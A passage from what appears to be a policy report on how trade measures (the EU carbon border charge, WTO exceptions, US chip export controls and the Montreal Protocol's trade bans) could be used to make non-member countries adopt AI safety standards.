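An exporter can reduce its bill without reducing its emissions by sending its cleanest products to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. Trade specialists call this resource shuffling. Neder's estimates show how much it could save Chinese exporters once the free permits have gone in 2034:

| Goods that China sends to the EU | Annual charge | Net effect on Chinese trade |
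|---|---|---|
| Average emissions for China | €1,385 million | Cost of €935 million |
| Lowest emissions available | €303 million | Gain of €147 million |

The net figures account for higher prices in Europe. European mills will charge more as they lose their free permits, which lets foreign sellers raise their prices too. A Chinese mill that makes clean steel may therefore earn more after the charge than before it.

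China would not need much clean steel to do this. It sells the EU 2.5 million tonnes of flat steel covered by the charge, or 0.8 percent of its flat steel production. Neder estimates that a single new low-carbon plant in Zhanjiang, owned by the steelmaker Baowu, could supply almost all of it if Baowu mixed the plant's output with an equal amount of scrap. Emissions would fall if the charge led Baowu to build more such plants, but not if mills merely relabelled shipments that were already clean, because the other 99 percent of Chinese flat steel would be as dirty as before.

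The December deal gives the Commission more power to act against harmful shuffling, and Neder says the EU is gradually closing the remaining routes. But it is hard to see how officials would prove a case, because companies ordinarily send each customer the product that meets that customer's rules.

An AI developer that kept a separate, compliant version for member countries would be doing much the same thing.

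### Who has resisted

Russia took the first formal step against the charge in May 2025 by requesting WTO consultations with the EU. It argued that the charge discriminates against foreign goods. Russia had little trade left to protect, because EU sanctions already ban most of its steel, but a ruling in its favour would help other exporters.

India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU is imposing its own carbon price on poorer countries, and China has made similar complaints. According to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), the dispute resurfaced at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, where countries called for talks on unilateral trade restrictions adopted for climate reasons. The objection has some merit because the charge makes no allowance for a country's income or past emissions,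 whereas UN climate agreements expect richer countries to do more.

The report also notes that producers with cheap renewable electricity could gain an advantage in Europe. But they need affordable finance to build low-carbon plants, which many developing countries lack. An AI standard would be open to the same complaint if only rich countries could afford the tests.

The United States asked for easier treatment, and in a joint trade statement of August 2025 the Commission noted American concerns about smaller exporters and promised to work on "additional flexibilities" in applying the charge. This was a much smaller concession than the exemption American companies later won from the minimum tax. The United States also had less at stake in the carbon charge, since it isn't a main supplier of the covered goods. The tax dispute is probably a better guide to how the United States would react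 to an AI import rule.

### Equal treatment and its exceptions

WTO members must treat similar products from all members alike, and must not treat imports worse than similar domestic products. The border charge's legality depends largely on whether two identical coils of steel are "similar" when one mill emitted twice as much carbon as the other. If they are, the EU needs a defence for charging more for one of them. Its best argument is that European mills face the same carbon price, so it couldn't keep giving those mills free permits while charging importers in full.

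A member can break these promises for certain purposes, including protecting human life or health and conserving natural resources that could run out. Even then, it must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries or use the rule as disguised protection for its own industry. The Centre for European Reform worries that charging for goods whose production emits hardly any carbon would make the EU's scheme look more like protection.

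The leading case on how a foreign company makes its goods concerns shrimp. The United States banned shrimp from countries that didn't make their fishing boats fit a device that lets sea turtles escape from nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate reason for such a ban, even though the boats were fishing in other countries' waters. It still ruled against the United States because of the way it had applied the ban:

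- It expected other governments to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, whatever their circumstances.
- It kept out shrimp from boats that did use the device if their country had no certificate.
- It had negotiated seriously with some countries in the Americas and given them three years to adjust, while the complainants got four months.

The United States then changed its guidelines to accept programmes that were "comparable in effectiveness", and it tried to negotiate an agreement on protecting turtles with the other countries. When Malaysia complained again, the Appellate Body upheld the revised rule in 2001. A country can therefore restrict imports because of how they are made abroad, but it must first make a real attempt to reach an agreement, and it must judge other countries' measures by their results.

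### Would an AI import rule survive?

Trager and colleagues included a legal appendix with their plan to certify countries. They think the exceptions could cover restrictions on AI products, and arguably restrictions based on how someone made the product as well. The main obstacle is the WTO's necessity test, which weighs four things:

1. how important the goal is;
2. how much the rule contributes to it;
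3. how much the rule restricts trade;
4. whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

They argue that AI risks are serious enough to satisfy the first part easily and to justify substantial restrictions. They expect import and export controls to pass the second and fourth parts as long as the controls reduce the risks and follow international standards, though the outcome depends on the details.

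The broad version of the import bar would probably fail that condition, while a ban on the models themselves has a reasonable chance of meeting it. Suppose a country bans a foreign chatbot whose developer has refused to test whether it helps people make biological weapons. The ban directly removes a risky product from the country's market, and it isn't obvious that a milder measure would work. Banning the electric drill from the earlier example, because an engineer designed it with an uncertified model, would do almost nothing for safety and would restrict far more trade. The chatbot ban would be harder to defend if people could download the same model from abroad.

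The shrimp ruling points to a more basic problem with certifying whole countries. A careful developer in an uncertified country is in the same position as a shrimp boat that used the turtle device but came from a country without a certificate. Members could fix this by letting individual developers prove that they meet the standard. But a developer could then sell a tested model to members and release untested ones in other countries, much as a steelmaker can send its clean steel to the EU and sell the rest elsewhere. Certifying whole countries prevents this but is harder to defend in court.

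Exempting a powerful holdout would also weaken the members' legal position. If members accepted American rules as equivalent but refused to consider similar Chinese rules, China could complain that they were treating two countries in the same position differently. Members would need to publish a test for equivalence and apply it to both countries.

Trager and colleagues also point to the WTO's agreement on technical regulations, which favours rules based on international standards. They suggest that their proposed AI organization could write those standards. A small club's standards might not count as international. In a 2012 dispute over American "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body refused to treat a group's standard as international because countries could join the group only by invitation. An AI club would be on firmer legal ground if any country could join on the same terms.

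### Why national security may not be enough

The WTO agreements also let a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security, which Trager and colleagues cite as a further defence. The wording seems to let the member decide what is necessary, and the United States has long argued that WTO judges can't question that decision.

In *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, Sekine reads the exception more narrowly. One part of it applies only during a war or another emergency in international relations. In a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a WTO panel interpreted this as armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability around a country. Ordinary political and economic differences don't count. Sekine therefore doubts that it would cover peacetime AI regulation.

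Other parts of the exception have no such requirement. One covers supplies for armed forces, which is too narrow for a rule about commercial chatbots. Another covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. It could protect an AI rule if the Security Council required one, but the United States and China can each veto that. If either had refused to join the club, it would be unlikely to support the rule.

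### When AI crosses the border as a service

A robot or a car with built-in AI is a good, but a chatbot used over the internet looks more like a service, and services come under a separate agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services. Some products could be either. Sekine gives the example of car navigation, which a company can sell as a device or a phone app.

The services agreement gives governments more freedom in some ways, because a member must open its market to foreign suppliers only in the sectors it has listed and only to the extent it has promised. A country that has made no promise about a particular AI service could restrict foreign access to it, although it would generally still have to treat suppliers from different countries alike.

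If a country has made a promise, an AI rule can conflict with it in two ways. The rule can limit the number of suppliers, and in a dispute over online gambling the Appellate Body treated a complete ban as a limit of zero. It can also set technical standards or licensing requirements that are more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. Sekine thinks the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, probably count as technical standards.

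The services agreement has its own exceptions for public order, health, privacy, safety and the prevention of fraud. They include a similar necessity test, which Sekine considers the biggest hurdle for the AI Act because keeping a product off the market restricts trade severely. Sekine still concludes that the Act can be consistent with WTO rules.

In practice, an AI rule that applied to services would be simpler to defend than one that applied to goods. The regulator would examine the model that customers use, so it wouldn't have to justify restricting a product that the model helped to make.

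### A court without appeals

Even a strong legal complaint may never produce a binding ruling. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for years, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear new appeals. A government that loses before a WTO panel can still appeal, which leaves the case unresolved and prevents the winner from getting WTO permission to retaliate.

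The EU, China, Japan, Britain and some other WTO members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. The United States, Russia and India have not joined. If China challenged a European AI rule, the case could therefore end in a binding decision, but if the United States challenged one, either side could block the decision by appealing.

If WTO rulings can't be enforced, trade law does less to limit the club of countries imposing AI safety minimums, but it also gives them less protection against retaliation. Washington has little reason to wait years for a ruling it may not be able to enforce when it can threaten tariffs immediately. WTO rules probably matter most to the middle powers, which depend on trade, can't easily win a tariff war, and would want to be able to tell other governments that their AI rule was lawful.

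### Safety has no equivalent of a tonne

The carbon charge can be precise because emissions are measured in tonnes, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from Germany or India. Officials can multiply tonnes by a price, subtract what the producer has already paid, and compare a tax in one country with a permit market in another. They still argue about what to count, such as whether to include emissions from making scrap metal or generating a factory's electricity. But verifiers have a common quantity to check, and in August 2026 the European Commission (2026) published guidance on how to check it.

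AI safety has no agreed unit, whereas carbon emissions are measured in tonnes. A steel mill that has paid 40 percent of the carbon price owes the other 60 percent, but a foreign developer that has run two of five required tests hasn't shown that its model is 40 percent safe. The model might fail the other three, and good results on cyberattacks can't make up for bad results on biological weapons. Members would have to judge whether another country's testing was good enough as a whole, and a government under pressure from the United States or China could distort that judgement more easily than a calculation of emissions.

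Computing power can be measured in a standard unit, but it is only an input to a model, and better algorithms keep making fixed thresholds outdated. Trager and colleagues add that regulators may need to know how efficient the best algorithms are to set the threshold well. Developers and their governments want to keep this information secret. Regulators could estimate it by comparing how much computation known models used with how well they perform, but the estimate would miss any advance that a company hadn't yet released.

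They also suggest that the organization could adopt a standard on one country's recommendation without seeing the technical reasons for it. That might work among allies, but in a trade dispute the country defending the rule has to show that the rule contributes to safety, and it would struggle to do so without having seen the evidence.

The EU has largely avoided the problem in its own AI law. Sekine observes that the AI Act requires companies to set up a risk management system but leaves them considerable freedom in designing it, and does not set a measured level of safety. An import rule could take the same approach. Officials could then check whether a developer had followed the required process, but two companies could follow it equally well and produce models with very different risks.

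The carbon charge's default values may be easier to copy than its price. The EU assumes that a steel mill without verified data has high emissions until the mill proves otherwise. Members of an AI agreement could likewise assume that an undocumented model is unsafe and keep it off the market until its developer provides test results. They would still have to agree on which results are good enough, but they wouldn't need to express that standard as a single number.

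## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls can affect a developer with no business in participating countries, as long as it needs their chips. The main example is the American rules that keep advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, away from Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces them. The rules' stated aim is to limit military and intelligence uses of AI in rival countries, not to make models safer, which affects what a safety agreement could borrow from them.

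### How American law covers a sale between two foreign companies

American law can require a licence in two ways for the sale of a chip that a Chinese company designs and a Taiwanese company makes, even if the chip never enters the United States.

The minimum-content (*de minimis*) rule covers a foreign product if controlled American parts, software or technology make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. If a Japanese company sells a chip-making machine for $10 million and $1.8 million of that is controlled American parts, the American share is 18 percent, so the rule would cover a sale to Iran but not one to China. BIS can also set the threshold at zero. In 2023 it did this for certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, unless the exporting country controlled the same machines itself.

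The foreign direct product rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if it was made in a factory whose major equipment is such a product. The item must also be going to a destination or customer that the rule names. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule can cover almost any advanced chip. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper that argues for tighter controls, says the rule also covers the vast majority of equipment makers in allied countries.

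The United States first used the rule on a large scale in 2020, against the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, stopped supplying Huawei that September, although neither company is American. TSMC needs American machines, software and maintenance to keep its factories running. A foreign company that defies the rule risks losing access to American technology, paying fines and having assets seized, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. This export rule works wherever a supplier depends on American technology, whereas the undertaxed profits rule works only where a group has a subsidiary in an adopting country.

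### One chip from Taiwan to Shanghai

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to make 10,000 of them.

1. TSMC works out how powerful the chip is. BIS uses a score called total processing performance: the trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 8,000. The main threshold for control is 4,800.
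2. TSMC checks whether American law covers the sale. The chip may contain no American parts, so the minimum-content rule may not apply. The foreign direct product rule does, because of the software and machines behind the chip. Compute Law Blog gives almost the same example and concludes that the sale needs a BIS licence.
3. TSMC can't simply accept the customer's description of the chip. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued in January 2025, officials presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer is an approved one or other evidence rebuts this.
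4. TSMC applies for a licence. BIS starts from the presumption that it will refuse, so in practice TSMC turns down the order.

The third step resembles the default values in the EU's carbon border charge, which also count against a company without good records. BIS added it after the controls failed to keep TSMC-made silicon from Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million pieces of AI-chip silicon made by TSMC. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

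### Who holds the chokepoints

| Stage | Main countries | Leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Nvidia, AMD |
| Design software | United States | Synopsys, Cadence |
| Fabrication | Taiwan, South Korea | TSMC, Samsung |
| Lithography | Netherlands, Japan | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Other chip-making machines | United States, Japan | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
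| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |

High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough that the processor doesn't sit idle. ASML has a monopoly only on the newest kind of lithography machine. Nikon and Canon compete with it on older kinds, which Chinese factories can still use to make fairly advanced chips.

The Dutch government has kept ASML's newest machines out of China since 2019, after American lobbying. When the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell China many other machines, so American companies stood to lose business to them without China losing much. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began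 requiring them for the more advanced of ASML's older machines in September.

In December 2024 the United States added 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers, widened the foreign direct product rule and restricted high-bandwidth memory, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. The wider rule on chip-making machines exempted countries with similar controls of their own, including Japan and the Netherlands. This exemption is a form of recognition of equivalence, because it accepts an ally's own export controls in place of the American rule.

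### From the first controls to the country tiers

The October 2022 controls restricted chips that were fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing versions for China with slower connections, including the H800. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

A year later BIS replaced the test with one based on total processing performance, which covered the H800. It also extended the controls on chip-making machines to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Since November 2023 companies headquartered in any of these countries have needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate.

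In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published a worldwide system in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It had three tiers:

- The United States' 18 closest allies could buy advanced chips almost freely.
- Most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy.
- China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none.

In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying with this framework, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that seven Republican senators had asked for its withdrawal, partly because they expected the limits to push countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes.

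The announcement caused confusion about whether the 2023 headquarters rule still applied. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported concerns that Chinese AI companies might have bought Nvidia's best chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 BIS published guidance stating that the rule remained in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as resolving an ambiguity that the withdrawal had created.

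### Selling the H200 for a 25 percent charge

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the money. A BIS rule put this into effect in January 2026. Under it, BIS considers applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the usual threshold.

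Covington (2026) sets out the conditions. The seller must show that American customers won't face delays. Its total sales to China of a chip such as Nvidia's H200 can't exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States, and it can't sell to military buyers. The Chinese buyer must check who uses the chips remotely and describe its physical security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

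Because of the laboratory test, H200s that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to go through the United States before they go to China. BIS would still presume refusal if they were shipped directly. When the chips enter the United States, the importer pays a 25 percent duty, or $7,500 on a $30,000 chip. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses are exempt. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the charge is an import duty.

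China then discouraged the purchases. Mayer Brown cites reports that Chinese customs had temporarily stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies not to buy them unless necessary. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence by December 2026, although its less advanced chips still earned $2.4 billion in China in the latest quarter.

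### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could often rent them in another country's data centre. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to cloud services. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case.

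The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s, at one data centre or across several that operate together. The H200 is as fast as the H100 at these calculations, so by the earlier arithmetic, 760 of them would need about 15 days for a training run of 10²⁴ operations and more than four years for one of 10²⁶. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips without a licence to train a mid-sized model, but not a frontier one.

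The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. American companies operating there are exempt if suppliers file reports. The Commerce Department may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, including through import restrictions and new licence requirements (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A government in Malaysia or Thailand can thus reduce its risk by policing its data centres, but China has no comparable option.

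### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026 congressional leaders were preparing to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed, Senator Tim Scott, endorsed the measures on 3 December. None was yet law. Faisal summarises them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
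- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines by companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron.

The MATCH Act comes closest to a backstop. American officials would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls. They would then certify either that the allies had done so or that diplomacy had failed and further delay would harm national security. If the allies had not acted, the Commerce Department would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies. The trigger is fairly clear, the deadline is short, and a government can avoid the rule by passing its own law. However, the standard the Act enforces is about which customers to refuse, not about AI safety.

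European governments object to having American rules imposed on them. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed". Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Negotiators later softened the servicing rules to require ASML to get permission to maintain restricted machines in China, instead of banning the work outright.

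An AI safety agreement that relied on chip export controls would face the same problem. The country with the broadest legal power over chip supplies could make its allies join, but the allies' companies would bear much of the cost. The allies would probably comply more willingly with a rule they had helped to write.

### What the controls have achieved

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China had about 15 percent. Its data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the shares are rough.

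Smuggled chips have narrowed the difference. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s in one place, which is unlikely, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in just over a week.

Known prosecutions cover fewer chips than that. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, or roughly 5,000 at $30,000 each. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people over about $2.5 billion of servers, some of which had allegedly gone to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smuggling continues. Nash (2026) reported in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*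 that federal investigators were looking into possible illegal rerouting and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian companies.

China's own production doesn't yet make up for the missing imports. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. But Nvidia makes millions of chips a year, and most of them are faster. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in late 2025 that Huawei was producing about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia, and that this would fall to 2 percent by 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster.

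The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese developers can also catch up through distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers but have not kept them far behind. It is hard to say how large the gap would have been without the controls, since American companies also spend more.

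Chinese developers have given some of the best evidence that chips matter. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful, but the estimate is plausible for a company that trains on rented chips.

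A delay like that could help a safety agreement by giving developers in participating countries more time to test their models without losing their lead, but it would not give Moonshot any more reason to test its own.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chips?

Nvidia has long argued that the controls help its Chinese competitors. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025, saying Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to about half in four years. On this view, each sale Nvidia loses gives Huawei money for research and gives Chinese programmers a reason to write software for Huawei's chips. Once that software exists, customers may not return even if the controls end. Chinese state media make a similar case. Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, presents the MATCH Act as only making China stronger.

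Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced ambitious self-sufficiency targets in 2015, years before the controls. Its reluctance to let companies buy H200s also supports this view, since Beijing was protecting domestic chipmakers when Washington was willing to sell.

They also argue that a shortage of machines and memory limits Chinese chipmakers more than a shortage of customers does. If Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes, losing Nvidia as a rival doesn't let it make more. Imported H200s would then mostly add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's chips.

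This reply is convincing for the next few years but less convincing in the long run. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that only ASML makes. It had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. If the engineers succeed, the most important chokepoint will weaken. Chips would give a safety agreement more leverage now than in ten years, and using that leverage would reduce it by making China more determined to replace foreign suppliers.

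### Rare earths and China's own controls

China can also restrict exports that other countries depend on. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric cars, missiles and many industrial machines. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which some specialised chips need. China banned exports of both to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after a large expansion of American chip controls. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in response to American tariffs, and some European car-parts factories soon had to stop work.

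In October 2025 China announced rules that closely resembled the American ones. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods, such as magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The rules also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much like the foreign direct product rule. China would review exports for making advanced chips, or for AI with potential military uses, case by case.

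The threat worked quickly. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce at the end of that month, and China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States in turn suspended a new rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the US suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it.

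China can also put pressure on American allies. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China. These chips are simple but essential in cars, and carmakers in several countries ran short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. When Congress took up the three chip bills in July 2026, Beijing again warned of damage to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

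A group that withheld chips from China over AI safety should expect to lose some supplies of its own. It could reduce this risk by building stockpiles and refineries first, but new refineries take years.

### Who the buyer is, not what it does

American export controls on advanced chips depend mainly on where a company has its headquarters. If China adopted a strict AI safety standard, with independent testing before release and heavy fines for careless developers, a company in Beijing would still need the same licences to buy these chips, while a British company that tested nothing could keep buying as many as it could afford.

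A holdout can't escape the chip controls by regulating AI, which is the main difference between these controls and the backstops in tax and climate policy. A low-tax country can keep other governments from collecting the top-up tax by collecting it first, and a steelmaker can reduce its carbon charge by emitting less. To escape the chip controls, a holdout would have to change its relations with the United States enough to come off the list of embargoed countries. The controls therefore give its government no reason to adopt safety duties. They may even make an agreement harder to reach, if Chinese officials conclude that talk of AI safety is another way to hold their country back.

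There are reasons to base export controls on who the customer is rather than on its safety practices. An exporter can look up where a customer is headquartered but can't judge the quality of its safety programme. A government might also meet every civilian safety duty and then give the chips to its armed forces, so a control meant to limit a rival's military strength can't rely on safety promises.

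### Conditions in the tiers and licences

Some chip rules have made access depend on changes in conduct. In October 2024 BIS created an authorisation that let data-centre operators receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they met certain security requirements. The January 2025 tiers extended this approach to most of the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as giving access to companies and destinations willing to accept safety and security measures.

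A country in the middle tier could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s by 2027 under the general limit, and roughly twice that if its government reached an agreement with Washington. Companies that met strict security standards could exceed the limit. Small orders were exempt. A buyer could receive chips with a total score of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

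The tiers allowed these countries more chips if they had better security. But the conditions were mostly meant to prevent theft and diversion, and countries in the bottom tier could not get more chips by meeting them. The H200 terms of 2026 allowed conditional exports to Chinese companies, but these conditions also included few of the duties a safety standard would contain.

| Duty or feature | Tiers of January 2025 | H200 terms of January 2026 |
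|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | No | No |
| Protecting model parameters | Yes, for powerful closed models | Partly, through limits on sharing them |
| Reporting accidents | No | No |
| Open to Chinese companies | No | Yes |

The H200 rule requires an independent test of the chip. BIS could set a different condition, such as an evaluation of any large model the buyer trains. Proposals to tie chip exports to safety certification would apply a similar condition to whole countries.

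Buyers that badly want chips have accepted demanding terms. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems as it sought closer ties with American suppliers. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced chips each to G42 and a Saudi company, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Buyers like these have few other sources, so they might also accept a safety test.

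China is a harder case. It discouraged purchases of the H200 even when Washington was willing to sell, so the offer of chips may not be enough to persuade it to change its laws. Chinese developers might accept a safety test in return for better chips, but their government could still forbid the deal. For the offer to work, Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would keep supplying China if it complied, despite their rivalry.

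Conditions on chip sales give little leverage after the chips are delivered, because the buyer can meet them until then and ignore them afterwards. Renting out chips gives more leverage, because the data centre can cut off a customer that stops complying. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS can already license data centres that serve Chinese customers, and it could make each licence conditional on those customers testing their largest models.

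## Older regimes that reach non-members: ozone, aviation and money laundering

The minimum tax, the carbon charge and the controls on AI chips are only a few years old. Three other regimes have put pressure on outsiders for decades: the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, the safety audits used in international aviation, and the public lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Trager and colleagues modelled their plan for certifying countries partly on the aviation and money-laundering regimes.

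### Ozone: banning trade with outsiders

The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the layer. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required cuts in CFCs and later a complete phase-out.

One article of the treaty covers trade with countries that haven't joined. Under the current text, UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to:

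- ban imports of the original group of chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to non-members from 1993;
- draw up a list of products that contain the chemicals, and ban imports of those products from non-members;
- decide by 1994 whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them;
- discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and give no new subsidies or export credits for it.

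The original 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol banned only developing-country members from exporting CFCs to non-members. Rich members could still sell CFCs to non-members, but from 1993 those sales counted towards their own limits.

The import ban began in 1993 and covered products including refrigerators, car air conditioners, spray cans and portable fire extinguishers. Members never used the option to extend it to products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards washed in a CFC solvent. A customs officer could test the coolant in a refrigerator, but a washed board carried no useful trace of the solvent. Members considered the question at their 1993 meeting, whose decisions UNEP lists, and concluded that a ban wasn't feasible. An import ban on goods designed with an uncertified AI model would face the same difficulty, since a model leaves no chemical residue at all.

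A country could avoid the trade bans without joining if it submitted its data and a meeting of the members found that it fully complied with the controls. WTO judges later found that the American shrimp ban lacked this flexibility. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* appears alongside a separate 1992 decision on Colombia, which joined the following year.

The treaty also treats a country as an outsider for any chemical whose controls it hasn't accepted. When members added new chemicals in London in 1990, a country that had ratified only the 1987 version risked losing trade in the new ones. The Global Atmosphere Division, a government office, warned in a memo that this would apply to countries that missed a deadline in 1993. A government therefore couldn't join once and ignore later amendments. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, because its standards would go out of date much faster. Members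 have also allowed time to adjust. In 2016 they agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, and the ban on trading them with outsiders doesn't begin until 2033.

### Why every country joined

In 2009 the Montreal Protocol became the first UN treaty that every country had ratified. Barrett and others give much of the credit to the trade bans. South Korea, for example, stayed out in 1987 and was developing its own CFC industry, but it also exported refrigerators and cars. It joined in 1992, the year before the ban on products took effect. Taiwan couldn't join because it isn't a UN member, but it phased out CFCs anyway, partly to protect its exports.

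Payments probably mattered more to China and India, which had large home markets and wanted help paying for new equipment. In 1990 members agreed to set up a fund for developing countries, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if both countries joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to meet the limits.

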